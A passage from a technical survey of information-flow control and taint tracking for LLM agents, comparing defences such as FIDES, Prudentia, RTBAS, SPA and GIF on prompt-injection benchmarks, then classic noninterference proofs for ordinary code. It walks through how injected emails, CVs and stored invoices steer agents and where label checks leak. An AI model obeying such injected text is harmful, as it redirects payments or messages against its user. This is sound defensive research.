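address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)
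send_email(recipient = address, body = "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which variables each value came from. Since "address" came from "email", which a stranger may have written, "address" is untrusted too. The policy for send_email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter sends the reminder only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise it asks the user.

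CaMeL requires users to write and maintain these policies, and its designers acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests. Its plans are also rigid because they cannot depend on what tools return while the agent is running, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, is more flexible. It stores data in a variable only if showing that data to the planner would make the conversation's label more restrictive. For example, if an email has a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body, the planner reads the timestamp and receives a variable name in place of the body. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it adds the body to the conversation and makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks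 protected calls from then on.

Such designs make agents safer by limiting what they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several of them to ten kinds of agent, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. The patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025).

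### Forwarding, summarising and scheduling

Costa and colleagues compare designs on three tasks for an office assistant that can read email, send messages and create calendar events.

The simplest task is to send a colleague the top three emails in the user's inbox. The planner calls the email tool and receives a variable in place of the emails' text, then passes that variable to the messaging tool as the message text. The user's request determines both tools and the recipient. An ordinary agent would make the same two calls, but it would read the emails before making the second. A policy that requires a trusted decision would therefore block the ordinary agent's message, even though the user asked for it.

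To send the colleague a summary, the planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the emails and sends the resulting variable without reading it. The wording of the emails cannot affect the agent's choice of action, so it cannot redirect the message or cause a payment. However, the design cannot ensure that the summary is accurate. An email might contain an instruction to leave the summary empty, and the quarantined model might follow it.

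In the scheduling task, the agent checks whether any of the emails asks for a meeting and creates a calendar event if one does. Let w₁ be a set of emails that includes a meeting request, w₂ a set that does not, and u the user's instruction. The user wants

```
P(w₁, u) = create an event
P(w₂, u) = do nothing
```

Noninterference requires these two actions to be the same, so no agent can satisfy it and also do the task. The rule needs an exception, or endorsement, that lets the emails influence this decision. FIDES can limit that influence as follows:

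1. The planner calls the email tool and receives a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the reply to true or false.
3. It inspects the reply.
4. If the reply is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The restriction in step 2 relies on constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit the required format. An injection in an email can make the model's reply wrong, but it cannot carry instructions to the planner. A stranger can therefore choose between two courses of action, which is one bit of influence.

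That limit applies only to whether the agent creates an event. The time, title and guest list still come from the email through steps 4 and 5. If the calendar sends invitations automatically, a stranger could choose who receives them. A designer can prevent this by requiring a trusted guest list or having the user approve the list.

### How twenty answers add up

If the agent asks a yes-or-no question about each of 20 emails and acts on each answer separately, the emails' contents can determine which of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 courses of action it takes. Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. With three options for each of 20 emails, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible courses of action.

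These numbers may exaggerate the danger, because the planner still works out each course of action from the user's request and a series of fixed answers. A million ways of choosing which of 20 meetings to add to a calendar might all be harmless. But if the user has asked the agent to pay every invoice that looks genuine, one wrong answer can cost money.

Labels in FIDES record the type and trustworthiness of data, but not how many answers have been combined. Joining two labels keeps the less restricted type, so joining one true-or-false label with another gives the same label again. A conversation containing 20 true-or-false answers therefore has the same label as a conversation containing one, and a policy that accepts the first answer will accept all 20. To limit their total influence, a designer would need a separate rule, such as a maximum number of answers per task.

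### Noninterference for integrity, explicit secrecy for confidentiality

The integrity rule in FIDES gives noninterference for protected tool calls if the policy makes no exceptions for short answers or user approvals. To see why, we can compare two runs with the same user request, trusted data and random draws in the models, but different wording in a stranger's email.

Until the planner inspects the email, its conversation is the same in both runs, because a variable name stands in for the email's text. The planner therefore makes the same tool calls, and if it inspects the email, it does so at the same point in both runs. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks every later protected call. So the two runs contain the same protected calls, with the same values for every argument that the policy requires to be trusted.

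This argument assumes that the planner receives no other information about the untrusted text, which is not always true. If a tool returns a separate variable for each email, the number of emails is visible to the planner. A stranger could then influence the planner by sending more emails, unless the list itself is labeled untrusted.

Error messages may also let untrusted text influence the planner. Kolluri and colleagues report a run in which a quarantined model failed to extract a password-reset link from an email. After receiving the error message, the planner inspected the email itself. If the wording of an email can cause such a failure, a stranger can influence when the planner inspects text, and therefore which protected calls remain possible. To prevent this, the software would also have to hide the failure from the planner. Kolluri and colleagues describe a similar gap in f-secure,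 a 2024 system. It came with a formal proof, but its working version let untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for confidentiality than for integrity. Its integrity policy checks the labels on both the decision to make a call and the call's arguments, while its confidentiality policy checks only the label on the data that the agent sends. A secret may therefore influence which call the agent makes. For example, an agent that has read a private calendar may accept or decline an invitation, even though either answer reveals something about the user's schedule.

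Costa and colleagues show that taint tracking can guarantee explicit secrecy, a property that covers direct copying of secrets but not this kind of inference. Suppose an agent starts with stored data d₁ and makes a particular sequence of tool calls. Let g be the function that describes how this sequence changes any stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂ with the same public data as d₁,

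g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data.

Under noninterference, the comparison would have to allow for the different calls that the agent might make when it starts with d₂. If those calls change the data according to h, the requirement becomes

g(d₁) and h(d₂) have the same public data.

Explicit secrecy applies the same calls to both sets of data, so it doesn't account for what the choice of calls reveals. The public result of accepting the invitation doesn't depend on the calendar, and neither does the public result of declining it. The agent therefore satisfies explicit secrecy even though its choice between the two depends on the calendar.

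Noninterference for secrets would prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data. The integrity rule imposes a similar restriction after the planner reads untrusted text, but in many tasks the planner never needs to read it. Private data is harder to avoid, because users often give an agent access to a calendar or files so that it will use them. Explicit secrecy is a reasonable compromise for such an assistant. It would be a poor choice where a single action could reveal something serious, as when an agent books a specialist appointment after reading a medical record.

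### Attacks and completed tasks in AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, such as making the agent transfer money. The tasks take place in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack. The researchers combined each user task with every attacker goal from the same setting, and the injected text named the tools the agent could use. The planner was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

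The researchers labeled a data field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This gives a clear test of the policy checks, but a company deploying an agent would have to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. Tool Filter, a defense that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools before it starts work, reduced that number to 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks turned off, because the planner could read untrusted text and then act on it. With the checks on, no injection led to an action that violated the policy.

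AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded a few successful attacks with the checks on, including three against FIDES. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found three kinds of error: the policy had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed some text without affecting what the agent did. The policy isn't meant to protect that text, though the change matters to a user who relies on it.

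The checks also stopped the agents from completing some legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row gives the percentage of tasks that are data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of tool calls depends on the contents of the data, as in the scheduling task.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
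| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy is meant to prevent this, so some of the lost tasks are ones that FIDES should refuse. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaks, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often made mistakes with variables. With o1, a later OpenAI model designed for reasoning, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

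The researchers tested a version without constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The results therefore give no evidence about how well yes-or-no answers work in practice.

Noninterference does not protect an agent from untrusted data that is wrongly labeled as trusted, as one banking task shows. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner read the amounts and dates, which were labeled as trusted, flagged one large amount as suspicious, and changed the password. It never read the untrusted transaction descriptions, so it broke no policy. But if strangers can send the user money, they can choose the amount, and a large enough payment might trigger a password change.

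### Results from newer models

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to FIDES. An unprotected agent may complete more tasks, but companies rarely let one act freely. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read data. An agent with taint tracking needs approval only when it cannot show that a call complies with the policy, so the researchers also counted approvals.

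Prudentia is a new agent built on FIDES. Its planner receives the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them, and it has to explain why it needs to inspect a variable before doing so. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions.

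The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged over repeated runs. The approvals are totals for all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with taint tracking | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
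| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any approvals, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals. This is much better than the 2025 results suggested, and some of the improvement comes from the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5 percent of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES.

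The researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that the user would correctly approve the necessary calls. A user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction would remove the protection against that instruction. Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, its average cost per task was roughly four to ten times that of the ordinary agent with taint tracking, depending on the setting. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce this cost.

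Prudentia and an ordinary agent were tested against attacks in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. WASP's 84 test cases use simulated versions of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. Depending on the model, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 29 percent of the GitLab cases and 36 to 61 percent of the Reddit cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step. WASP does not include data-dependent tasks, which are harder.

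### Early deployments

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. By default, it stores untrusted tool results in variables and uses a quarantined model to process them. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add experimental taint tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line. The tracking covers only some of the tools in GitHub's own server and does not yet support servers from other suppliers.

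The GitHub server can now attach labels to the data it returns. It labels files and bug reports from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but it can mislabel data. If an employee copies a stranger's message into a private bug report, the server labels any instructions in the message as trusted.

Like FIDES and CaMeL in their original forms, Prudentia assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. For example, it does not protect against malicious instructions in a tool's description, because the planner treats the description as trusted text.

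A developer can also lose the protection by forgetting to label a tool. Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so an agent could read strangers' emails through such a tool and act on them without triggering the integrity check. Microsoft has asked developers whether this data should count as untrusted instead. That would be a safer default for an agent that can spend money or send messages, but it would block more legitimate actions until developers labeled their tools.

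## Limiting the spread of labels in an agent

Taint tracking can stop an agent from working even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a venue's web page for parking, email an agenda to colleagues, add Friday's meeting to the calendar and pay the rent. The request contains everything the agent needs for the last three actions, and the policy requires all three to depend only on trusted data.

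| Step | Conversation's label before the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the venue's web page | trusted | allowed, and the conversation becomes untrusted |
| Email the agenda | untrusted | blocked, or sent to the user for approval |
| Add Friday's meeting | untrusted | blocked, or sent to the user for approval |
| Pay the rent | untrusted | blocked, or sent to the user for approval |

The web page is unrelated to the agenda, the meeting or the rent. If the agent had read it last, all four steps would have succeeded. This is label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels until they block useful actions.

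Label creep helps explain why the policy checks in Costa and colleagues' tests kept an ordinary agent from completing most Slack tasks. If the software asks the user instead of blocking the call, the user gets repeated requests for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the planner, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 32.4 requests over the AgentDojo tasks that an ordinary agent with taint tracking completed. That was fewer than the 48.2 for an agent that asked before every consequential call, but still enough to tire a user.

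### What the layout of a system can change

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own conversation and label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much a designer can reduce label creep by changing the connections between agents. Their simulator uses no language model and represents a task as a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. An agent that calls a sensitive tool receives a "high" label, as does any agent that receives or relays its results. Nothing lowers a label once an agent has it.

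The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. The researchers compared nine layouts of five tool-calling agents, including a ring, a star with a central coordinator and a mesh that links every pair of agents. They measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced a high label or ran under one.

Denser networks, those with a larger share of the possible links, lost less utility (the rank correlation between density and lost utility was −0.96). In a sparse network, results often have to pass through other agents, which pick up the results' labels. In a star, for example, once the coordinator has relayed a salary record, everything it relays afterward also carries the high label. With four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than an ideal layout with exactly the links each task needed, while the mesh matched the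 ideal layout.

Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But each link between agents is another channel to monitor, and when every agent is linked to every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190.

Even the ideal layout lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent label creep. This loss is partly built into their measure, which counts any call that introduces a high label as lost. A task with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 must therefore lose at least 50 percent under any layout. A more substantive reason is that a call that uses a sensitive result inherits that result's label, however directly the result arrives.

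A simulation like this can isolate the effect of layout and test millions of runs with little compute. It can't show how many real tasks would fail, because a call made under a high label is blocked only if the policy forbids it. The simulator also passes no information when work moves to an unrelated tool call, whereas a real coordinator might send part of its conversation. The figure of −0.96 is a rank correlation across nine layouts and doesn't measure how much utility a denser network saves.

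### Removing text and answering again

A system can also drop a label if it removes the text that carried it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks for the population of New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. Ordinary taint tracking labels the answer untrusted, although the trusted page is enough to answer the question. Their method works as follows:

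1. The model writes a draft answer from all the documents.
2. The software sets aside the untrusted documents and calculates how probable the same draft would be given only the trusted ones.
3. If the draft is still nearly as probable, the software discards it, and the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
4. The software returns the new answer with a trusted label.

The test in step 3 uses perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. For a draft of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

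perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The draft passes if removing the documents raises its perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, which was 0.2 in the agent tests. If every token has a probability of 0.9 with all the documents, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the probabilities fall to 0.8 without the untrusted page, the perplexity rises to 1.25 and the draft passes. If they fall to 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2 and the answer keeps its untrusted label.

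The researchers wrote 40 agent conversations. The untrusted document was unnecessary in 20 of them, and the method correctly removed the untrusted label in 17 of those with a small Llama 2 model and 19 with a large one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 45 percent of cases with the small model and 80 percent with the large one.

Results on news articles were weaker. The small model relaxed the label correctly in 57 percent of the cases where this was possible. When it relaxed a label, about 23 percent of the time it had dropped a document needed for the correct answer. The new answer still came only from documents with the permitted label, but it could be incomplete or wrong.

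*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea at each step of an agent's work. Before the agent acts, a screener reads the whole history and picks out the passages that matter for the next step. The software joins the labels of those passages and masks everything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. The planner then chooses its next tool call based on what is left. If the combined label does not satisfy the policy for that call, the software asks the user.

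In the opening example, the screener should find that the venue's page is irrelevant to the rent. The software would then mask the page, and the payment could go ahead under a trusted label. But if one untrusted passage is relevant, all other untrusted text stays visible too, because it has the same label. The call is then untrusted and needs approval.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant passages. The other has the agent write a preliminary message, then uses a small model's attention scores to estimate which passages influenced it. (Attention scores are internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token.)

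With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One other attack succeeded because its injected text was in a passage labeled trusted. Without attacks, utility fell by 10 percent with the language-model screener and 7.4 percent with the attention screener. The agent completed only 22 percent of Slack tasks with the language-model screener and 33 percent with the attention screener, because many of those tasks involve acting on untrusted web pages and the test refused the tool calls they required instead of asking a user. Either screener roughly doubled the cost of a banking task.

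A separate test measured the effect on approvals in 37 tasks involving private data. An agent that asked every time made unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. The software masks the private data in such cases, so the likely result is a failed task rather than a leak.

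### Whether removed text can influence its own removal

Zhong and colleagues state that mistakes by the screener in RTBAS cannot compromise security, because the planner never sees the masked text. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that their guarantee holds even if a prompt injection leads the system to choose the wrong label, since the final answer comes only from documents that the label permits. Both arguments are correct about the content of the final answer. But the RTBAS screener reads the untrusted text before deciding what to mask, and Siddiqui and colleagues choose the label using a draft written from all the documents. In both systems, text can therefore influence whether the software removes it.

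To see what this means for noninterference, let t be the trusted text and w the stranger's message, and suppose the policy requires the action to be trusted:

```
w removed:  the agent takes action A(t)
w kept:     the software blocks the action or asks the user
```

The wording of w cannot change A(t), so a stranger cannot redirect a payment or alter its amount. But the wording can change which of the two lines applies, so two different messages can lead to different outcomes, which violates the strict equation. The system still guarantees that a stranger can influence only whether a trusted action happens, not what it contains. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that an attacker could add distracting documents to stop the system from relaxing a label.

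Influence over whether an action happens can still be harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a venue's deposit unless the venue has written to cancel. A dishonest venue could word its cancellation so that the screener classifies it as irrelevant. The software would mask the message, and the agent might pay the deposit under a trusted label.

A blocked action can also affect later ones. For example, a user may want a flight only if the agent can't book a train. A stranger whose text gets the train booking blocked might then cause the agent to book the flight. To prevent this, the software would have to label the record of the blocked booking as untrusted. Fenton's program exposed the same kind of gap in early taint tracking.

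The problem is worse when there are more than two labels. Suppose each document has its own label, and the policy accepts answers from either of two colleagues, Ana and Ben. Ana's email says a meeting is on Thursday, and Ben's says Friday. A stranger's message also says Friday, and leads the model to write "Friday" in its draft. If Ben's email alone makes this draft probable, the software might discard the other two messages and return "Friday" with Ben's label. The text of the answer then comes entirely from Ben's email, but the stranger's message helped select Ben's answer over Ana's. This cannot happen with only two labels, because both methods keep all the trusted text.

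A system can avoid the problem by choosing what to remove without reading it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the label an answer needs is known in advance, the software can retrieve only documents with permitted labels. For example, if a policy requires payments to be trusted, the agent could prepare every payment from trusted text alone. They compare their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each label and gives each run only the data that label permits. These approaches restore noninterference for the protected action, but the agent cannot use untrusted text even when the task requires it.

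### Estimating influence inside the model

*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence without removing anything. In its example, an agent screens job applicants for an employer that requires five years of relevant experience. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction and 27 bits to the employer's criteria.

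A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much small random changes to a passage's embeddings would alter the probabilities of the model's next token. The researchers prove that, under a smoothness condition,

true local influence ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)  as τ → 0,

where τ is the variance of the random changes, Id is the identity matrix, and M records how strongly a change in each direction affects the output. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. A computer has checked the proof, which the researchers call local soundness.

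The theorem is local, so it covers only tiny changes around the message the model read. Noninterference compares that message with any other message a stranger could have written, which might be far away in the space of embeddings. A small GIF score therefore does not show that a different message would have produced the same action.

The score can even be small when a passage has determined the output. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the first probability p. If a small change to a passage would shift the log-odds of that choice by d, the formula for M gives an effect of p(1 − p)d². This is 0.25d² when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001d² when p is 0.999. An injection that makes the model almost certain to choose the attacker's address could therefore produce a low score. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every passage, so it does not change their ranking. GIF's tests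 use these rankings instead of the absolute scores.

The rankings work fairly well. The researchers tested six open-weight models on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which measures leaks of private data. They counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens came from an injection or from private data, then scored how well that count separated runs that broke the policy from runs that did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

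| Benchmark | GIF | Attention scores, as in RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The comparison covers only the ranking methods, because RTBAS also masks text before the agent acts. In GIF's practical version, a second language model reads the one to three most influential passages and decides whether to allow the action. This was about as accurate as having the same model read the entire run, or more accurate. Showing it only the top passage used 63 to 73 percent fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. A model much smaller than the agent's own can also produce the ranking.

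These checks run after the agent's model has read the untrusted text and proposed an action. If the ranking misses the relevant passage or the second model makes a mistake, the action goes ahead. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so they were not designed to evade GIF. The method seems useful for warning a user or showing why an action looks suspicious, but a low score is not a good reason to remove an untrusted label. A safer use would be to let GIF choose which labels to mask, then generate the action again without the text that carries them. The guarantee would then come from removing the text, with the same remaining weakness as RTBAS.

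### Planning around the policy

An agent can avoid some label creep by reading untrusted text later, or by not reading it when it doesn't need to. Kolluri and colleagues' agent Prudentia can do this because its planner has access to the labels and policies. Before inspecting untrusted text, the planner must list the calls it plans to make afterward. In the opening example, it could send the email, add the meeting and pay the rent before opening the venue's page.

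The guarantee is the same as in FIDES because the software still checks every call. A planner's mistake about the policy can waste time or cause an extra approval request, but it can't authorize a forbidden call.

With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent compared with 75.7 percent. Prudentia needed fewer approvals for two reasons. It was less likely to read untrusted text when the task did not require it. When the task did require it, the planner could either ask the user to endorse the text or continue with an untrusted conversation. Continuing is better if no protected calls remain, because it avoids an unnecessary request.

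Prudentia has no equivalent way to declassify secrets. Whether sharing private information is acceptable depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have the user approve each call. An attacker cannot suppress these approval requests, because the software triggers them, but might influence what the user sees in them. The researchers leave the design of a safe approval screen to future work.

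### Labels that last across requests

Starting a new conversation for each request removes old labels from the planner's context, but this is risky if the agent stores its results. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the stored details have lost their label, either the instruction or the account number could cause a fraudulent payment.

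SPA keeps the label with the stored data. It handles each request in four stages:

1. The planner reads the request and a list describing stored results, but not the results themselves. It writes a complete plan in a small programming language.
2. A checker follows the labels through the plan before any tool runs. If a step depends on a condition, the step also takes the condition's label, whichever branch the agent will later follow.
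3. If the plan complies with the policy, the software carries it out exactly as written. The planner receives no results and cannot revise the plan.
4. The software stores the results with their labels. A later plan can retrieve them only with those labels attached.

On Tuesday, the planner can see that an invoice is available and write a plan to pay it. The checker finds that the account number is untrusted and rejects the plan. Having a quarantined model summarise or extract the details would not help, because its output inherits the invoice's label.

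Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting each of its 97 tasks into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

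The 0.2 percent in the last row includes two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

SPA's checks stopped about 53 percent of runs on the original AgentDojo, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. So although SPA protects stored data, it does not reduce label creep, which now continues from one day to the next. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling each field of a document separately, setting different requirements for different arguments of a tool, and allowing limited endorsements after an explicit check.

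Untrusted text may still influence later planning indirectly. If a step fails, SPA stops the request, and it stores results only after a successful run. A stranger who can make a step fail can therefore change the list of stored results that the next planner reads.

The tests provide little evidence about delayed attacks, the main danger SPA is meant to prevent. In one comparison, Girrens and Wang turned off the label checks and let later planners read the stored data directly. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6 percent of runs, up from 0.3 percent when planners saw only descriptions. They conclude that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of this risk and call for tests using attacks designed to stay dormant until a later request.

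## Proving the guarantee for program code

FIDES, RTBAS and SPA all check labels for each task, after the user has made a request. An analyst can often check ordinary program code just once, before anyone uses the program. A successful proof covers every possible input, including combinations that no tester would try. Denning and Denning's compiler procedure worked this way in 1977. Later researchers proved that such checks guarantee noninterference and developed other checks that reject fewer harmless programs.

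### Security types

A type records what sort of data a variable holds, so that a compiler can reject a program that multiplies a name by a date. A security type also records a label. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned Denning's analysis into typing rules and proved that every program that obeys them satisfies a form of noninterference. With only two labels, barred and free, the main rules are:

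- A program may store a value in a free variable only if it computed that value from free variables alone.
- Inside a branch that depends on a barred variable, a program may not assign anything to a free variable.

In this small program, the age group is barred and "refuse" is free:

```
refuse := false
if age_group >= 6 then refuse := true
```

Both assignments use only constants, so they obey the first rule. The second line breaks the second rule, so the compiler rejects the program. Fenton's program fails for the same reason.

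Each feature of a programming language needs its own rule. A tutorial, *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, describes a leak through an array, which is a numbered list of values. In simplified form:

```
a[secret] := 1          (every other entry is 0)
for each position i:
    if a[i] = 1 then leak := i
```

The program never stores the secret in the array, but the position of the 1 reveals it. To prevent this, the rules can require any array that a program indexes with a secret to carry the secret's label.

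Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, had a computer check the proof for a simple language without threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The programmer only has to label the variables, and the compiler does the rest. But the rules also reject harmless programs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, point to programs like this one:

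```
decision := age_group
decision := 0
```

The final decision is always 0, yet the first line breaks a rule.

### Dependence analysis

A dependence graph has a node for each statement in a program. An arrow runs from one statement to another if the second may use a value that the first computed, or if the first determines whether the second runs. If no path of arrows leads from the barred input to the decision, the program satisfies noninterference for that input.

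Suppose a tax program reuses a variable called "temp":

```
temp       := religion
church_tax := church_rule(temp, wage)
temp       := wage
wage_tax   := wage_rule(temp)
```

Under the typing rules above, a variable keeps one label throughout the program. "Temp" holds the employee's religion at first, so it must be barred, and the compiler rejects the last line. In the dependence graph, the last line uses only the value from the third line, which comes from the wage. No route leads from religion to wage tax, so the analysis accepts the program.

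It still rejects some harmless code:

```
if religion = 1 then allowance := 100 else allowance := 100
wage_tax := wage_rule(wage - allowance)
```

Both branches do the same thing, but the graph records only that religion determines which branch runs. The user has to mark the barred inputs and the protected outputs, but not the variables in between.

### Comparing two copies of a program

Noninterference is a condition on pairs of runs, while most verification tools check one run at a time. Barthe and colleagues' method, self-composition, gets around this by joining two copies of the program:

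```
d1 := P(g1, u)
d2 := P(g2, u)
check that d1 = d2
```

A single run of the combined program contains two runs of P. If the check succeeds for all values of g1, g2 and u, then P satisfies noninterference.

One way to prove this is to work through the program with symbols in place of numbers. The two-threshold loan program has four possible paths:

| Age group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| below 6 | at least 6 | approve |
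| below 6 | below 6 | refuse |
| 6 or above | at least 8 | approve |
| 6 or above | below 8 | refuse |

The tool looks for two paths that lead to different decisions at the same score. The first and last rows both apply at a score of 7, so the proof fails and the tool can report a counterexample, such as groups 5 and 6 with that score. The score-only program has two paths, one for scores of at least 6 and one for scores below 6. No score satisfies both conditions, so the proof is complete without running the program on any of the 100 input combinations. The proof would be just as short if scores went up to a billion. Teuber and Beckert report that KeY, a theorem prover for Java programs, can prove noninterference for the score-only program.

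Self-composition also handles the harmless programs that the other methods reject:

| Program | Security types | Dependence analysis | Self-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the age group, then overwrites it with 0 | reject | accept | accept |
| Uses religion to choose between identical branches | reject | reject | accept |
| Score-only loan program | accept | accept | accept |
| Two-threshold loan program | reject | reject | reject |

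Self-composition is, in principle, a correct test for every program, but no tool can always find the proof. Loops are a common difficulty because the user may have to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop, and finding one can take considerable expertise.

### The German wage tax

German employers must deduct wage tax before they pay their staff. If the calculation is wrong, an employee may wait more than a year for part of their wages, or never receive it if they don't file a tax return. The government publishes the rules as 26 pages of flowcharts and as a Java program of about 1,500 lines. The program also computes church tax from the employee's religion, and a programming mistake could let religion affect the wage tax.

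A mistake of this kind would be easy to make because the program keeps its data in variables that every part of the code can change, and it uses many of them for several purposes. If one calculation left a value based on religion in a shared variable, a later calculation might use it.

Testing every case is impossible. The program has 35 inputs, and 21 of them can be any integer. If those 21 are 32-bit integers, they alone allow 2⁶⁷², or about 10²⁰², combinations. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷. Testing a sample could miss a mistake that occurs only for certain combinations, such as one particular pension allowance with one particular tax class.

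Teuber and Beckert analyzed the versions for 2015 to 2023 with Joana, a tool that builds dependence graphs for Java programs. The tool showed automatically that religion does not influence the wage tax in any of them. A type system that gives each variable a single label could easily have rejected the program because it reuses variables. The result covers the government's Java code, so a payroll company that writes its own version from the flowcharts would need to check that version separately.

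### A programming language for agents

An agent's software is also a program, but part of it calls a language model, and the model may write more code while the agent is running. Garby, Gordon and Sands designed the LLMbda calculus, first published in February 2026, to make proofs about such programs possible. It is a deliberately small programming language, so a proof about its few operations covers every agent that anyone writes in it. Three of them deal with the model's conversation:

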